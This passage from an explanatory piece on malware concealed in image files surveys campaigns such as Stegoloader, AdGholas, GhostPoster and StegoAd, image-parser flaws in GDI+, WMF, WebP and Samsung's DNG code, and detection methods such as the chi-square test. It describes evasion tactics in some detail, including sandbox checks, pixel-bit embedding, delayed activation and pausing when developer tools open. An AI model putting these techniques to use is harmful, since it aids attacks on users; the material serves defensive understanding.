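| ZeusVM (2014) | List of target banks | After the end of a JPEG | Malware already installed | Updates to the list that looked harmless |
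| Stegoloader (2015) | Main part of the malware | Last bits of a PNG's colour values | A small program bundled with pirated software | Code that was never saved to disk |
| AdGholas, including Stegano (2016–2017) | Script | Transparency values of pixels | Another script in the advertisement | Access to large advertising networks |
| Cerber (2016) | Ransomware | Encrypted bytes added to a JPEG | A Word macro | A download that looked like a picture |
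| SyncCrypt (2017) | ZIP archive with ransomware | Added to a JPEG | A script attached to an email | A download that looked like a picture |
| VeryMal (2019) | Script | Pixel values | Another script in the advertisement | Access to advertising networks |
| Password stealers (2025–2026) | Program encoded as text | Between markers in a JPEG | A script from an email attachment | Free hosting on ordinary websites |
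| GhostPoster (2025–2026) | Script | After the end of a PNG icon | The browser extension that owned the icon | Approval by extension stores |
| StegoAd (2026) | Scripts | Mostly after the end of PNG and WebP images | Browser extensions | Approval by extension stores, and harmless-looking downloads |

### Commands, settings and stolen data

Office computers download pictures all day, so malware can use image downloads to communicate with its operators without attracting attention. The malware in Shady RAT, an espionage campaign that became public in 2011, downloaded images with commands hidden in them. A firewall that let staff browse the web would normally let these images through.

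Mosuela (2016), a researcher at the security company CYREN, writes in *How It Works* that Duqu hid encrypted data in images and sent them from the victim to the attackers. The SANS Internet Storm Center mentions that thieves who broke into online shops in 2016 also hid stolen card details in image files. In both cases, the attackers' code put the data into the image on the victim's side, and the attackers extracted it elsewhere.

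ZeusVM waited for the user of an infected computer to log in to a bank on its list, and could then transfer money during the session. Malwarebytes explains that the bank could not recognise these transfers as fraudulent because the real customer had logged in. The operators kept the list in a picture on a server, so they could change the targets without reinstalling anything. In late 2014, another banking trojan, Neverquest, hid information about its backup server in an image so that it could still receive commands if defenders shut down the main server.

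### Stegoloader

Dell SecureWorks (2015) described a more careful design. Stegoloader came with programs that generate licence keys for pirated software. In a sample that Mosuela examined, one program displayed the key generator while a second installed the malware unseen. This second program was the loader, and it worked in four steps:

1. It checked whether a researcher might be watching. It quit if the mouse pointer never moved or moved at every check, or if certain security or analysis programs were running.
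2. It downloaded a PNG from a legitimate image-hosting site.
3. It used GDI+, the Windows component that Microsoft had to repair in 2004, to read the pixels, and collected the least significant bit of each colour.
4. It decrypted these bits with a key stored in the loader, checked that the result was undamaged, and ran it in memory.

Stegoloader did not exploit any bug in GDI+. It used the component to read an image, just as an honest program would.

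The loader never wrote the picture or the decrypted code to the disk, so a scanner that searched the disk could find only the loader itself. The code from the picture could report which software the victim had installed and which websites they had visited. If a victim seemed interesting, the operators sent further modules, including one that stole passwords. These modules came directly from the operators' server and were not hidden in a picture.

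Mosuela thought storing data in pixels was better than ZeusVM's method of appending it, because content filters could easily block files with appended data, and predicted that other criminals would also use pixels. Some did, but GhostPoster and StegoAd were still appending code to images ten years later. The browser stores that offered their extensions evidently were not reliably blocking such files, though doing so may have been easy.

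### Advertisements with a script in their pixels

AdGholas was a criminal group that placed malicious advertisements on legitimate websites. *Massive AdGholas Malvertising Campaigns Use Steganography and File Whitelisting*, by Proofpoint, dates the group's operation to 2015 and says it appeared to stop after Proofpoint alerted the advertising networks. But ESET (2016) found malicious advertisements that had been running on popular news sites since at least October 2016. ESET called the attack Stegano and said nine days later that it was a new wave of AdGholas.

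A pixel in a PNG can have a transparency value as well as three colour values. SC Magazine reports that the attackers stored a script in the image by slightly altering the transparency values. The advertisement's own script read these values and reassembled the hidden script, which then sent selected visitors to an exploit kit, a package of attacks on known bugs. The kit targeted Internet Explorer users with a vulnerable version of Flash Player and usually installed either Gozi, which steals data, or the banking trojan Ramnit.

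Victims did not have to click on anything, because the browser ran the advertisement's script by design and a bug in Flash let the attackers install their malware. Someone whose Flash Player had no exploitable bug could see the same banner without harm, so looking at the picture was not enough to cause an infection.

Trend Micro saw AdGholas use the same exploit kit, also known as Astrum, again in May 2017. By mid-June the kit was delivering ransomware.

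VeryMal used a similar method against Mac users in 2019. A script in the advertisement turned the pixel values of a small image into code, which sent the visitor to a fake Flash update. VeryMal had to persuade the victim to install the update, but it did not need a bug in the browser.

### Macros and scripts as loaders

Cerber, a family of ransomware, used both a Word macro and a JPEG. When the victim opened a Word document and allowed its macro to run, the macro downloaded a JPEG and extracted the ransomware from it. A mail scanner therefore had only a document without ransomware to inspect, and a web filter had only a picture download. If Word had blocked the macro, the JPEG would have been useless to the attacker.

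The makers of SyncCrypt emailed a script instead of a macro. The script downloaded a JPEG with a ZIP archive inside, unpacked the archive and started the ransomware. LokiBot, which steals passwords, also arrived through phishing emails with its code in a PNG, according to Chaganti and colleagues.

Attackers also use images because many websites will store them. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2023), a post on a blog about web technology, points out that many sites accept image uploads because people generally consider these files harmless. The hacking group Diamond Sleet put the second stage of an attack in a PNG and stored it on three such services, including the picture-sharing site Imgur and the code-hosting site GitHub, which a company can hardly block if its programmers need it. The first stage, already running on the victim's computer, fetched the PNG from one of these services.

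In the campaigns that delivered password stealers in 2025 and 2026, a script from an email attachment generally downloaded a JPEG from an ordinary website, looked for text between two markers, and decoded it into a program that installed the stealer. The attackers made little effort to hide the text in the file, and a scanner that searched for the markers could have found it.

### GhostPoster

Browser extensions are small programs that add functions to a browser, such as blocking advertisements or translating text. Every extension has an icon, and the stores that distribute extensions expect an image file in the package.

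In December 2025, Koi Security reported that a Firefox extension called Free VPN Forever kept malicious code in its logo. The extension had been in Mozilla's store since September and had more than 16,000 installs. Whenever it started, it read its logo as raw bytes, searched past the end of the picture for a marker of three equals signs, and ran the code that followed. A reviewer who read only the extension's script files would have seen the routine that extracted the code, but not the code itself.

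The code in the logo was only a downloader. It fetched a larger program from the attackers' server, and the extension then:

- replaced other people's referral codes on shopping sites, so that the attackers received the commission
- added tracking to every page the user visited
- removed security settings that websites send to protect their visitors
- opened invisible pages to earn money from fake advertising traffic

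The user could still shop and browse as usual, and had little reason to suspect anything.

The malware waited at least six days before it became active. It then contacted the server every 48 hours but downloaded the larger program only about 10% of the time. An analyst who watched seven check-ins over about two weeks had a 48% chance of seeing no download (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Over 60 days the extension would check in 30 times, and the chance of no download would fall to about 4%, so a user who kept it installed that long was still very likely to receive the program.

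Koi found 16 more Firefox extensions that contacted the same servers, and the 17 together had more than 50,000 installs. Only some kept code in an image, while others downloaded their scripts directly or disguised the servers' addresses in their own code. Koi thinks the attackers were testing which method worked best.

A month later, LayerX's *Browser Extensions Gone Rogue* reported 17 more extensions for Firefox, Chrome and Edge, with more than 840,000 installs. One of them, Google Translate in Right Click, accounted for 522,398 of those installs. LayerX traced the operation to 2020 and concluded that it began on Edge. It also described a variant with 3,822 installs that copied the code from its image into the browser's storage, then waited about five days before contacting a server.

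Mozilla and Microsoft removed the extensions they knew about from their stores. LayerX warned that copies already installed would keep working until users removed them.

### StegoAd

Microsoft's *Inside StegoAd* (June 2026) describes 119 malicious extensions for its Edge browser (117 elsewhere in the document), published through more than 90 developer accounts. They posed as ad blockers, translators, video downloaders and similar tools, and worked well enough to earn good reviews. Microsoft thinks the attackers had been active since at least 2021 and began hiding code in images in March 2024.

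They changed their hiding places several times:

| Method | Extensions | Installs, where Microsoft gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Code appended to the extension's own PNG icon | 4 named | – |
| Code in a PNG that the extension downloaded later | About 12 | More than 350,000 |
| Code appended to a WebP image, from late 2025 | 2 named | – |
| Code stored as unusual characters or in a font file | 4 named, including both WebP extensions | – |
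| Code in a PNG renamed as a settings file, March 2026 | 1 named | 28,000 |

Microsoft says the attackers moved to WebP because detection of code in PNG files had improved. They only needed a format that scanners checked less often, not a subtler method.

The extensions usually waited three days or more after installation, and some ran their malicious code in only 10% of sessions. If someone opened the browser's developer tools, the extension stopped its malicious activity for at least two days. The server checked each request and sent an empty reply to anyone who did not appear to be using an infected extension. To obtain the full code, Microsoft had to infect browsers of its own and record what the server sent them.

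Most of the extensions made money by redirecting shoppers through links that earned a commission. But the server could also send any script to the victim's browser. One script captured Google passwords and then the additional code that many accounts require at login. Another stole administrators' passwords for WordPress websites and recorded how to look up each site's traffic, presumably so the attackers could pick out the most valuable sites. A third collected the cookies that keep users logged in.

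GhostPoster and StegoAd appear to be largely the same operation. Paganini (2026) notes in *StegoAd* that both hid code in icons and shared some extension names. They also used the same two main servers and shared at least one Google Analytics account. Twelve of LayerX's 17 extensions have the same IDs as extensions on Microsoft's list. Those 12 account for about 786,000 of LayerX's 840,000 installs, so adding the published totals would count many users twice. Microsoft has not named the attackers, but Paganini reports that Koi has linked one of their servers to a Chinese operation it calls DarkSpectre.

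### How many people StegoAd harmed

Microsoft says the campaign "impacted" 2.6 million users and that all of them were exposed to the full set of malicious scripts. The figure doesn't measure how many people lost money or passwords. Paganini describes the same figure as installs. Cimpanu (2026), in *Microsoft disrupts StegoAd operation*, notes that Microsoft did not say whether it covers only Edge or other browsers too, and thinks the real total is probably much higher.

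Some users must have removed an extension before it became active. Malwarebytes notes that some extensions went on to the next stage in only about 10% of attempts, but that users in the other 90% were safe only for that attempt. As with GhostPoster, users were less likely to escape the longer they kept the extension installed, so most long-term users were probably exposed to at least some of the malicious code. Microsoft gives no figure for stolen passwords, hijacked accounts or money lost.

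Images may have delivered the first malicious code to anywhere from 378,000 to about 2.4 million of the 2.6 million users. Microsoft gives installs for two image methods, which total about 378,000, or 15% of all users. About 66 other extensions, with an estimated 200,000 or more installs, kept their first payload in scrambled text. Microsoft does not break down the remaining two million or so. Some users whose first payload did not come in an image may have received an image later, because the attackers also used a 1.6-megabyte PNG to send out a list of shopping sites.

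### What the attackers gained from using images

Every attack needed a loader, which reached the victim's computer separately from the image, through a Word macro, a pirated program, a script in an advertisement or an extension that the user chose to install. The image then made the attack harder to notice.

Hiding code in an image helped attackers pass some checks but not others. GhostPoster hid code in its icon, which helped it through store review because the icon was part of the package that reviewers examined. Some StegoAd extensions downloaded a PNG after store review, so the image wasn't in the package and could only help disguise the download. Stegoloader's loader could fetch its image from a legitimate website, so blocking known malicious servers would not have stopped the download.

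The StegoAd extensions that downloaded a PNG also had a main address that delivered the same payload without an image. The PNG was the backup, so the disguise was probably not essential. No published comparison shows how long similar extensions survived with and without images, so it is unknown how much the images helped.

Seven of the eleven cases in the first table used crude hiding places, such as bytes after the end of the picture. This proportion probably overstates how often attackers choose them, because researchers can describe only what they find, and appended data is easier to find than data in pixels. Still, GhostPoster and StegoAd lasted for years, so a crude method was enough to get past some of the largest browser stores.

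### Whether the practice is growing

Researchers have described malware in images as a growing threat since at least 2015. Dell SecureWorks thought Stegoloader might be part of a new trend because it was the third such family its team had seen, and Dark Reading's *New Malware Found Hiding Inside Image Files* (2015) reported it as the third example in a year. Yet in 2021, Chaganti and colleagues still described such malware as rarely seen, with too few known samples to train detection software well.

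Three families in a year is a small number, and it reflects what one team happened to study. The Criminal Use of Information Hiding initiative (CUING), in which researchers worked with Europol, compiled cases for 2011 to 2016. Its figures cover publicly identified malware, including malware that hid data outside images. A yearly count can rise because attackers use the method more, because more researchers look for it, or because journalists and security companies write about it more.

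The year of a report can also be misleading. Dell SecureWorks traced Stegoloader to the end of 2013 and said it had attracted little public attention since then. After the company published its analysis in June 2015, Mosuela wrote that the malware had emerged in 2015. A list of cases by year could therefore show an increase in 2015 that had begun two years earlier. It could also count Stegano and AdGholas, or GhostPoster and StegoAd, as separate cases, although each pair appears to be largely one operation.

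Koi discovered GhostPoster when its software flagged an extension that read its own logo in an unusual way. Within about six months, three companies had published lists that together contained well over 100 extensions, some of them several years old. The number of known cases jumped in 2026 mainly because researchers now knew which servers and code to look for.

The large figures attached to individual campaigns don't show a trend either, because they measure different things:

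| Campaign | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AdGholas, from 2015 | Up to 1 million a day | Computers drawn in by the advertisements |
| AdGholas, from 2015 | Thousands a day | Infected computers |
| Stegano, late 2016 | More than 1 million in two months | Users who were shown the advertisements |
| GhostPoster, December 2025 | More than 50,000 | Installs of 17 extensions |
| GhostPoster, January 2026 | More than 840,000 | Installs of 17 further extensions |
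| StegoAd, June 2026 | About 2.6 million | Users of 119 extensions, including 12 from the previous row |

Only Proofpoint's second figure for AdGholas counts infections. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, the group infected less than 1% of the computers it drew in on its busiest days. Readers can easily confuse exposure with infection. ESET said that more than a million users had been shown the Stegano advertisements, but the SANS Internet Storm Center later summarised ESET's findings as "millions of victims".

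Attackers have kept using images since 2011 and have extended the method from spying and bank fraud to advertisements and browser extensions. The record does not show whether a larger share of malware uses images now than ten years ago. To find out, researchers would have to use the same tools to check a random sample of malware from each year. Even then, they would undercount payloads hidden in pixels, which those tools are most likely to miss.

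## Images that were said to run code, and images that did

In June 2002, the antivirus company Network Associates announced a virus, Perrun, that infected JPEG files. Opening an infected picture could not infect a clean computer, and the announcement caused an argument in the industry. Other pictures did let attackers take over a clean computer, by exploiting bugs in the programs that opened them. Spyware makers still rely on such bugs.

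### Perrun

Perrun arrived as a Windows program. According to F-Secure, it first installed an extractor and registered it as the program that Windows used to open JPEGs, then appended a copy of itself to the JPEGs in the current folder. When the user opened an infected picture, the extractor copied the virus out of the file and ran it, then passed the picture to the usual viewer. Perrun skipped any JPEG that already ended in the letters "alco", so it never infected a file twice.

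The Register reported that Perrun infected pictures only when the user opened them. But in both accounts, an infected picture did nothing on a clean computer, because the computer had no extractor to read the data at the end of the file.

Network Associates rated the risk as low but still issued a press release. A few hours later, its competitor Sophos called for "vendor restraint". Sophos' Chris Wraight said that experts who told people to suspect every picture should be ashamed, and compared Perrun to a cold that affects only people who already have runny noses. Virus Bulletin's *Crying wolf revisited* (2002) also criticised Network Associates, and noted that the company's researcher Vincent Gullotto had once complained to the magazine about another company's unnecessary warnings. David Emm, who worked on Network Associates' McAfee products, defended the interest in Perrun. He thought Perrun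 mattered less for what it was than for "what could follow it", according to CRN's *First Virus To Infect JPEG Files Discovered*.

Perrun could reasonably be called a JPEG virus. It copied itself into JPEGs, and those copies could run and make more copies. It needed other software to run, but so did the Concept virus, which did nothing on a computer without Word. Cohen had argued that whether a file is data or a program depends on what reads it, and on an infected computer the extractor treated JPEGs as programs.

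The argument against it is that Word was on millions of computers before Concept existed, while Perrun's extractor was only on computers where Perrun had already run. A JPEG infected by Perrun could therefore never spread the virus to a new computer. For anyone deciding whether to fear pictures from strangers, this is the stronger argument.

### A comment shorter than nothing

Two years before Perrun, *JPEG COM Marker Processing Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2000) described a JPEG that could attack a clean computer through the Netscape browser. The bug was in how Netscape read JPEG comments. The length recorded in a comment includes the two bytes that store it, so an empty comment has a length of 2 and any smaller length is invalid. Netscape subtracted 2 to find out how much text to read, but never checked that the length was at least 2.

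*Microsoft GDIPlus.DLL JPEG Parsing Engine Buffer Overflow* (Nick D., 2004) describes the same mistake in Microsoft's GDI+ component. GDI+ treated the result of the subtraction as a 32-bit number that could not be negative. Such a number can only be between 0 and 4,294,967,295, so a result below zero wraps round to the top of that range.

| Length in the file | After subtracting 2 | Number of bytes GDI+ tried to copy |
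|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 4,294,967,295 |
| 0 | −2 | 4,294,967,294 |

GDI+ then tried to copy about four gigabytes into a much smaller block of memory. The excess overwrote the records Windows used to manage memory, which an attacker could exploit to run code.

Netscape's developers fixed their bug by rejecting any length below 2. Solar Designer notes that Microsoft introduced the same bug about two years later, although the explanation and the fix were already public.

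Unlike most macro viruses, this exploit had a reliable signature. Nick D. suggested searching JPEGs for a comment marker followed by a length of 0 or 1. A scanner that reads the segments in order will almost never raise a false alarm, because no valid comment has such a length.

Removing the bug from people's computers was harder. Nick D. reported it in October 2003, and Microsoft released the first updates eleven months later, in bulletin MS04-028. In October 2004, Microsoft disclosed that its updates for Office XP and two other products could appear to install on some computers without doing so. In December it added updates for several more products. CISA warned in *Microsoft Windows JPEG component buffer overflow* that reinstalling a program with its own copy of the component could bring the bug back, and advised people to search their computers for the component by its file name.

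### The Windows Metafile flaw

Unlike a JPEG, a Windows Metafile (WMF) contains a list of drawing commands for Windows to carry out. Toulouse (2006) explains in *Looking at the WMF issue, how did it get there?* that programs used one of these commands to give Windows a piece of code to call so that the user could cancel a print job. When Microsoft added the WMF format around 1990, it allowed pictures to use this command too, because Windows trusted such files completely. Attackers later used the command to make Windows call their own code.

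Attackers were installing malware this way by 15 December 2005, according to stephanc's *Technical Analysis of MS06-001* (2006). Microsoft learned of the attacks on 27 December and released an update on 5 January. In the meantime, the programmer Ilfak Guilfanov published an unofficial patch. It blocked access to the command, according to Computerwoche's *What you need to know about the WMF vulnerability*.

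Visiting a malicious web page was enough to trigger the flaw. CERT/CC warned that on computers with Google Desktop Search, even indexing a malicious file could trigger it. Blocking files with the .wmf extension did not help, because Windows recognised the format from the contents.

It is debatable whether this was a bug or a design choice. Windows made no arithmetic error and carried out the command as Microsoft's programmers had intended. Some people suspected a deliberate back door, which Toulouse denied. But nobody had meant to let strangers' pictures run code. Internet Explorer itself already refused to process this type of command, though it could still pass the picture to another Windows program that would process it.

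WMF pictures could run code by design, so Microsoft's update removed the command that allowed it from pictures but left it available to programs (Microsoft 2006, bulletin MS06-001). Microsoft made this change within nine days but didn't block macros from the internet by default until 2022, probably because few people needed a picture that could cancel a print job, while many offices needed macros.

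### WebP and the limits of testing

In September 2023, Google fixed a bug in libwebp, a library for opening WebP images. Google's notice, quoted in Solar Designer's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023), credits Apple and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, with reporting the bug five days before the update. The notice described it as a bug in Chrome, but Cloudflare's *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability* points out that virtually every program that handled WebP images used the same library.

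Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* traces the bug to the tables that the library builds to decompress a picture. The library set aside enough memory for the largest tables a valid file could need. But it began writing each table before it finished checking that the table was valid, so an invalid one could extend past the end of that memory.

Google had tested libwebp extensively by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered files to see whether any cause errors. Fuzzing missed the bug because, to trigger it, a file had to contain four valid tables of the largest possible size, followed by a fifth that was invalid in a very specific way. Almost any other mistake made the library reject the file safely. After the fix, Google released a new fuzzing tool for this part of the library. Isosceles ran the tool for a while, and it did not find the bug either.

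Attackers had probably already used the WebP bug against an employee of a civil society organisation in Washington. Citizen Lab found that someone had attacked the employee's iPhone to install Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group. Isosceles infers from the timing and Apple's reports that the attack used the WebP bug, and Cloudflare also treats it as the bug used in the attack.

### Spyware in pictures sent to Samsung phones

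Between July 2024 and February 2025, people uploaded six pictures to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the pictures installed spyware called LANDFALL on Samsung phones. LANDFALL could record through the microphone, track the phone's location and copy photos and contacts. The uploads suggest that the targets were in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco.

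The pictures were in DNG, a format for unprocessed camera photos, although their file names ended in .jpg or .jpeg and suggested that they had arrived through WhatsApp. A DNG file can list processing steps for the viewer to apply, such as lens corrections. Project Zero (2025), Google's team for finding serious software bugs, explains that these steps can refer to a picture's colour layers by number. The pictures had three layers, numbered 0 to 2, but one of the malicious files included a step that applied to layer 5,125. Samsung's software didn't check the number, so it changed memory outside the picture.

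Each file also had a ZIP archive appended to it, with parts of the spyware inside. Each picture thus contained both a stored payload and the exploit that loaded it. A scanner that checked for appended data could have found the archive without knowing about the bug.

Unit 42 thinks the attack may have required no action from the victim. Project Zero is more doubtful, because WhatsApp is not meant to download pictures from unknown senders automatically. Unless the attackers had a way around this, the victim had to tap the picture once. After that, a Samsung background service would find and decode it on its own.

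Someone reported the bug privately to Samsung in September 2024, and Samsung fixed it in April 2025. The image code came from an outside supplier, Quramsoft. Jurczyk (2020) noted that a colleague had reported memory errors in Quramsoft's code in 2015.

### Uploads to web services in 2026

Websites also open pictures that strangers upload, for example to make thumbnails. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* describes how a security company used bugs in a library for HEIF and AVIF images to attack services including Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise. Some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads, but an AI model cut the time to develop an attack to between one and three days. The Hacker News' *Next.js Patches Critical AVIF and Windows Flaws Enabling Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports a related fix in Next.js, software for building websites.

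In October 2026, the developers of Pillow, an image library for the programming language Python, fixed several bugs. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reports that researchers used one of them to run a command just by having Pillow open a crafted image. Anthropic used its AI model Claude to find another in the code for lossless JPEGs, though the developers reported only a crash from that one. There were no known attacks.

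In the most widely publicised Pillow bug, Pillow passed the file's name to Ghostscript, which could run a carefully chosen name as instructions. The attack did not depend on the picture's contents, so inspecting every byte of them could have turned up nothing wrong.

In another recent case, attackers may have used a bug in Apple's graphics software against specific people, according to Zorz (2026) in *Apple squashes zero-day bug exploited in "extremely sophisticated" attack (CVE-2026-86950)*. The software handles both images and PDFs, and Apple mentioned only a malicious file. The Hacker News' *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges as WhatsApp PDF Checks Hint at Possible Delivery* (2026) reports signs that the file was a PDF rather than an image.

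### Defences against bugs in viewers

Updates remove a bug only after someone has found it and every program that contains the faulty code has received the fix. Chrome and Apple users got the WebP fix within days. Samsung took more than six months to fix the bug that LANDFALL used, and the first known LANDFALL picture appeared about nine months before the fix.

Developers can also write decoders in memory-safe languages, which prevent a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it. In such a language, GDI+'s four-gigabyte copy would have ended in an error, or at worst a crash. Solar Designer blamed the Netscape bug partly on the choice of language. But memory safety would not have prevented the Windows Metafile attacks or the Pillow attack through a file name, because neither relied on a memory error.

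The third defence is to decode images in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. Solar Designer recommended something similar for browsers in 2000, and Hacktron still recommends it for image uploads. Sandboxing makes attacks harder. When Project Zero (2026) built a test attack on Google's Pixel 9 phone, a bug in a media decoder gave the attack control of only an isolated process, and it needed a second bug to go further.

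Isolation fails if attackers can escape from the isolated process or avoid it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) describes an escape. The Pegasus attackers apparently avoided the iPhone's protected message viewer by putting the picture in the kind of attachment used for tickets and passes, which a different, unprotected process opened.

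None of these defences stops a picture that only stores data, because the viewer displays it correctly and has no fault to repair or contain. Stegoloader would have worked just as well with a flawless decoder, and isolating the image viewer would not have stopped it because its loader was a separate program.

Samsung's update stopped the LANDFALL pictures from installing spyware, but it did not remove the archives inside them. Text in the spyware suggests that it could watch WhatsApp's media folder for further payloads. If so, a copy already running on a phone could have collected those payloads without using the image bug again, and the update would not have stopped it.

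## Finding and destroying data hidden in images

A defender can search pictures for hidden data, destroy the data without searching for it, or catch the loader that would use it. Searching can reveal an attack, but it also raises false alarms. Destroying the data doesn't require deciding which pictures are suspicious, but it alters harmless pictures too. Catching the loader leaves pictures unchanged, but the defender must be able to monitor the computer where the loader runs.

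### Structural checks

A structural check reads an image file part by part and reports anything the format doesn't call for. For a JPEG, a program can list the segments and their lengths and report any bytes after the end marker. Running the check requires no knowledge of the payload.

*A JPEG With A Payload* (Stevens, 2025), a diary entry for the SANS Internet Storm Center, shows how to find data hidden in a JPEG that malware downloads when it runs. Stevens' tool jpegdump.py, which lists the parts of a JPEG, found data after the end of the image. The data looked like Base64, a way of writing any bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols, and it contained the Base64 form of the bytes that begin a Windows program. But it also contained the character @, which Base64 does not use.

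Stevens counted the characters and found every letter except A. Replacing each @ with an A turned the data into valid Base64, which decoded to a Windows program. The attackers' substitution could defeat a scanner that only tried standard Base64, but it did not hide the extra bytes.

Innocent pictures sometimes have extra bytes appended to them. *A study on the false positive ratio of Stegdetect* (Khalind, Hernandez-Castro and Aziz, 2013) tested 40,303 JPEGs from Google's image search and found appended data in 0.76% of them. Rejecting every such file would block about one picture in 130, and phones that append videos to photos may have raised that share since. But an analyst can often tell from the extra bytes whether they are a video or a program. A payload in the pixels is much harder to confirm, because it looks like noise.

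### The chi-square test

An attacker can overwrite the last bits of pixels or JPEG coefficients without changing the file's structure, so statistical steganalysis looks for changes in how often each value occurs.

As with JSteg, an encrypted payload evens out the counts within pairs of values that differ only in their last bit, such as 2 and 3. In this invented example, a payload has overwritten the last bit of every coefficient from 2 to 7:

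| Coefficient | Count before | Count after | Average of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 5,040 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 4,960 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 2,600 | 2,180 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2,220 | 2,200 |
| 6 | 1,300 | 1,110 | 1,100 |
| 7 | 900 | 1,090 | 1,100 |

The defender doesn't need the original picture. Overwriting moves values only within their pair, so each pair's total stays the same, and the defender can calculate its average from the suspicious picture alone. The chi-square test then measures how far the counts are from those averages:

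χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Here "observed" is the count of the even value in each pair, and "expected" is the pair's average. Before the change, the three pairs give 200 + 72.7 + 36.4 = 309.1. Afterwards they give 0.32 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.59. A very small result is suspicious here because the two counts in a pair are rarely so close in ordinary photos, whereas in most uses of this test a large result is the notable one.

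*Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (Provos and Honeyman, 2001) converts the result into a "probability of embedding". In the example, this is practically zero before the change and about 74% after. Despite its name, it measures only how well the counts fit those of an overwritten picture, not the chance that the picture contains a message. Some pictures with no hidden message fit too.

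The test can also estimate a payload's length. The program JSteg fills coefficients in order from the beginning of a picture, so Provos and Honeyman tested a growing portion of each one. The probability of hidden data stayed high until the test passed the end of the payload, then fell to zero.

Provos and Honeyman built these tests into Stegdetect and tried it on about 1,500 photos from one digital camera. It flagged none of the photos without hidden data. It missed about 2% of those with data hidden by JSteg, 15–60% of those with data hidden by JPHide, and about 60% of those with data hidden by an early version of OutGuess. The chi-square test doesn't detect data hidden by programs such as F5, which don't overwrite last bits.

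### A search of three million pictures

In February 2001, USA Today reported that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on the internet. Wired News reported that they were doing so on eBay and Amazon. None of the articles offered evidence that readers could check, so Provos and Honeyman, at the University of Michigan, looked for such messages themselves.

They downloaded more than two million JPEGs linked to eBay auctions and ran Stegdetect on them. It flagged about 17,000, of which some 15,000 seemed to contain JPHide messages. (The paper also says that it flagged over 1% of the pictures, which would be more than 20,000.)

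A flagged picture did not necessarily contain a message, so Provos and Honeyman tried to extract messages by guessing passwords. JPHide stores a short header with each message, containing the message's length and a check value. The wrong password almost always produces a nonsensical header, so a program can try every word in a dictionary and recognise the right one. Sixty computers together tried about 200,000 words per second. Provos and Honeyman also planted pictures whose passwords they knew, to check that the search worked. It found those passwords, but no message in any picture from eBay.

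In December, *Stegdetect 0.4 released and results from USENET search available* (Provos, 2001) reported results for another million pictures, these from an archive of the discussion network USENET. Stegdetect flagged about 20,000 of them, and a search with 1.8 million words and phrases again found no hidden message. Provos and Honeyman (2002) presented the study at a network security conference the following February.

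How much this rules out depends mainly on people's passwords. Provos and Honeyman cite a study in which a dictionary search could guess nearly a quarter of passwords. If the same was true of JPHide users' passwords, and Stegdetect flagged half of their pictures, each hidden message had about a one-in-eight chance of being found. If eBay had hosted 23 independent messages, the chance of finding none would have been below 5%. But people who hide messages may choose better passwords. If only 2% of their passwords were guessable, it would take about 300 messages to bring the chance of finding none below 5%. Even 300 would be only one picture in about 7,000, so the eBay study is good evidence against widespread use of JPHide on the site.

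The study is much weaker evidence about other methods. Provos and Honeyman could not confirm or rule out OutGuess messages, because too many wrong passwords produced a plausible header. The tests could not detect the newer version of OutGuess at all, and Stegdetect began checking for appended data only in January 2002, after both searches. A file like ZeusVM's sunset picture could have gone unnoticed among the three million. The study also provides little evidence about malware, whose writers can store a long random key in the loader and don't need a password that a person can remember.

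Some readers of the announcement objected that a million pictures was too small a sample. Provos replied that people posted about 50,000 images a day to USENET. At that rate, a million images is about three weeks of posts. That is enough to find a common practice, but it could easily miss a rare one or one confined to other websites.

Trei (2001), writing on the same mailing list, suggested a simpler reason for the result. Anyone could post encrypted messages openly to a USENET group meant for them. The network copied every message to thousands of servers, so an observer could not easily tell who a message was for. Hiding the message in a picture would only have added work and made the file larger.

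Newspapers kept reporting hidden messages in images. Provos quotes a New York Times article claiming that about 0.6% of millions of pictures on auction and pornography sites contained them. Stegdetect flagged a larger share of eBay pictures, so if the 0.6% figure came from a similar test, those pictures could all be false alarms.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 2%, and one picture in 100,000 is a carrier. Suppose too that the detector never misses a carrier. Among ten million pictures, the result would be:

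| | Carriers | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 100 | 199,998 |

Only 100 of the 200,098 flagged images contain hidden data, or about one in 2,000. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need more than 3,300 hours to check them all.

Nearly all the flags come from clean pictures because there are so many of them, so reducing the false positive rate helps much more than catching more carriers. If the detector caught only 80 of the 100 carriers, one flag in 2,500 would be real, which is not much worse. If it caught all 100 and had a false positive rate of 0.2%, about one flag in 200 would be real. For half the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.001%.

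The same detector is far more useful where carriers are common. If police seize a computer on which one picture in ten is a carrier, the detector flags all 100 carriers in every 1,000 pictures and 18 clean ones, so 85% of the flagged pictures are carriers.

Stegdetect's false positive rate also depended on its settings. Khalind and colleagues assumed that nearly all of their pictures from Google were clean. Stegdetect reported JPHide messages in 0.3% of the pictures at the lowest sensitivity, 6.8% at the default, and 58% at the highest. But a less sensitive test also misses more images that do contain messages, and the study did not measure how many.

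These results are much worse than on the photos from a single camera, where Stegdetect raised no false alarms. Provos and Honeyman noticed that drawings and pictures with plain backgrounds often triggered it, and that many pictures on the web were lower quality than the photos they had used to calibrate it.

### What current detectors achieve

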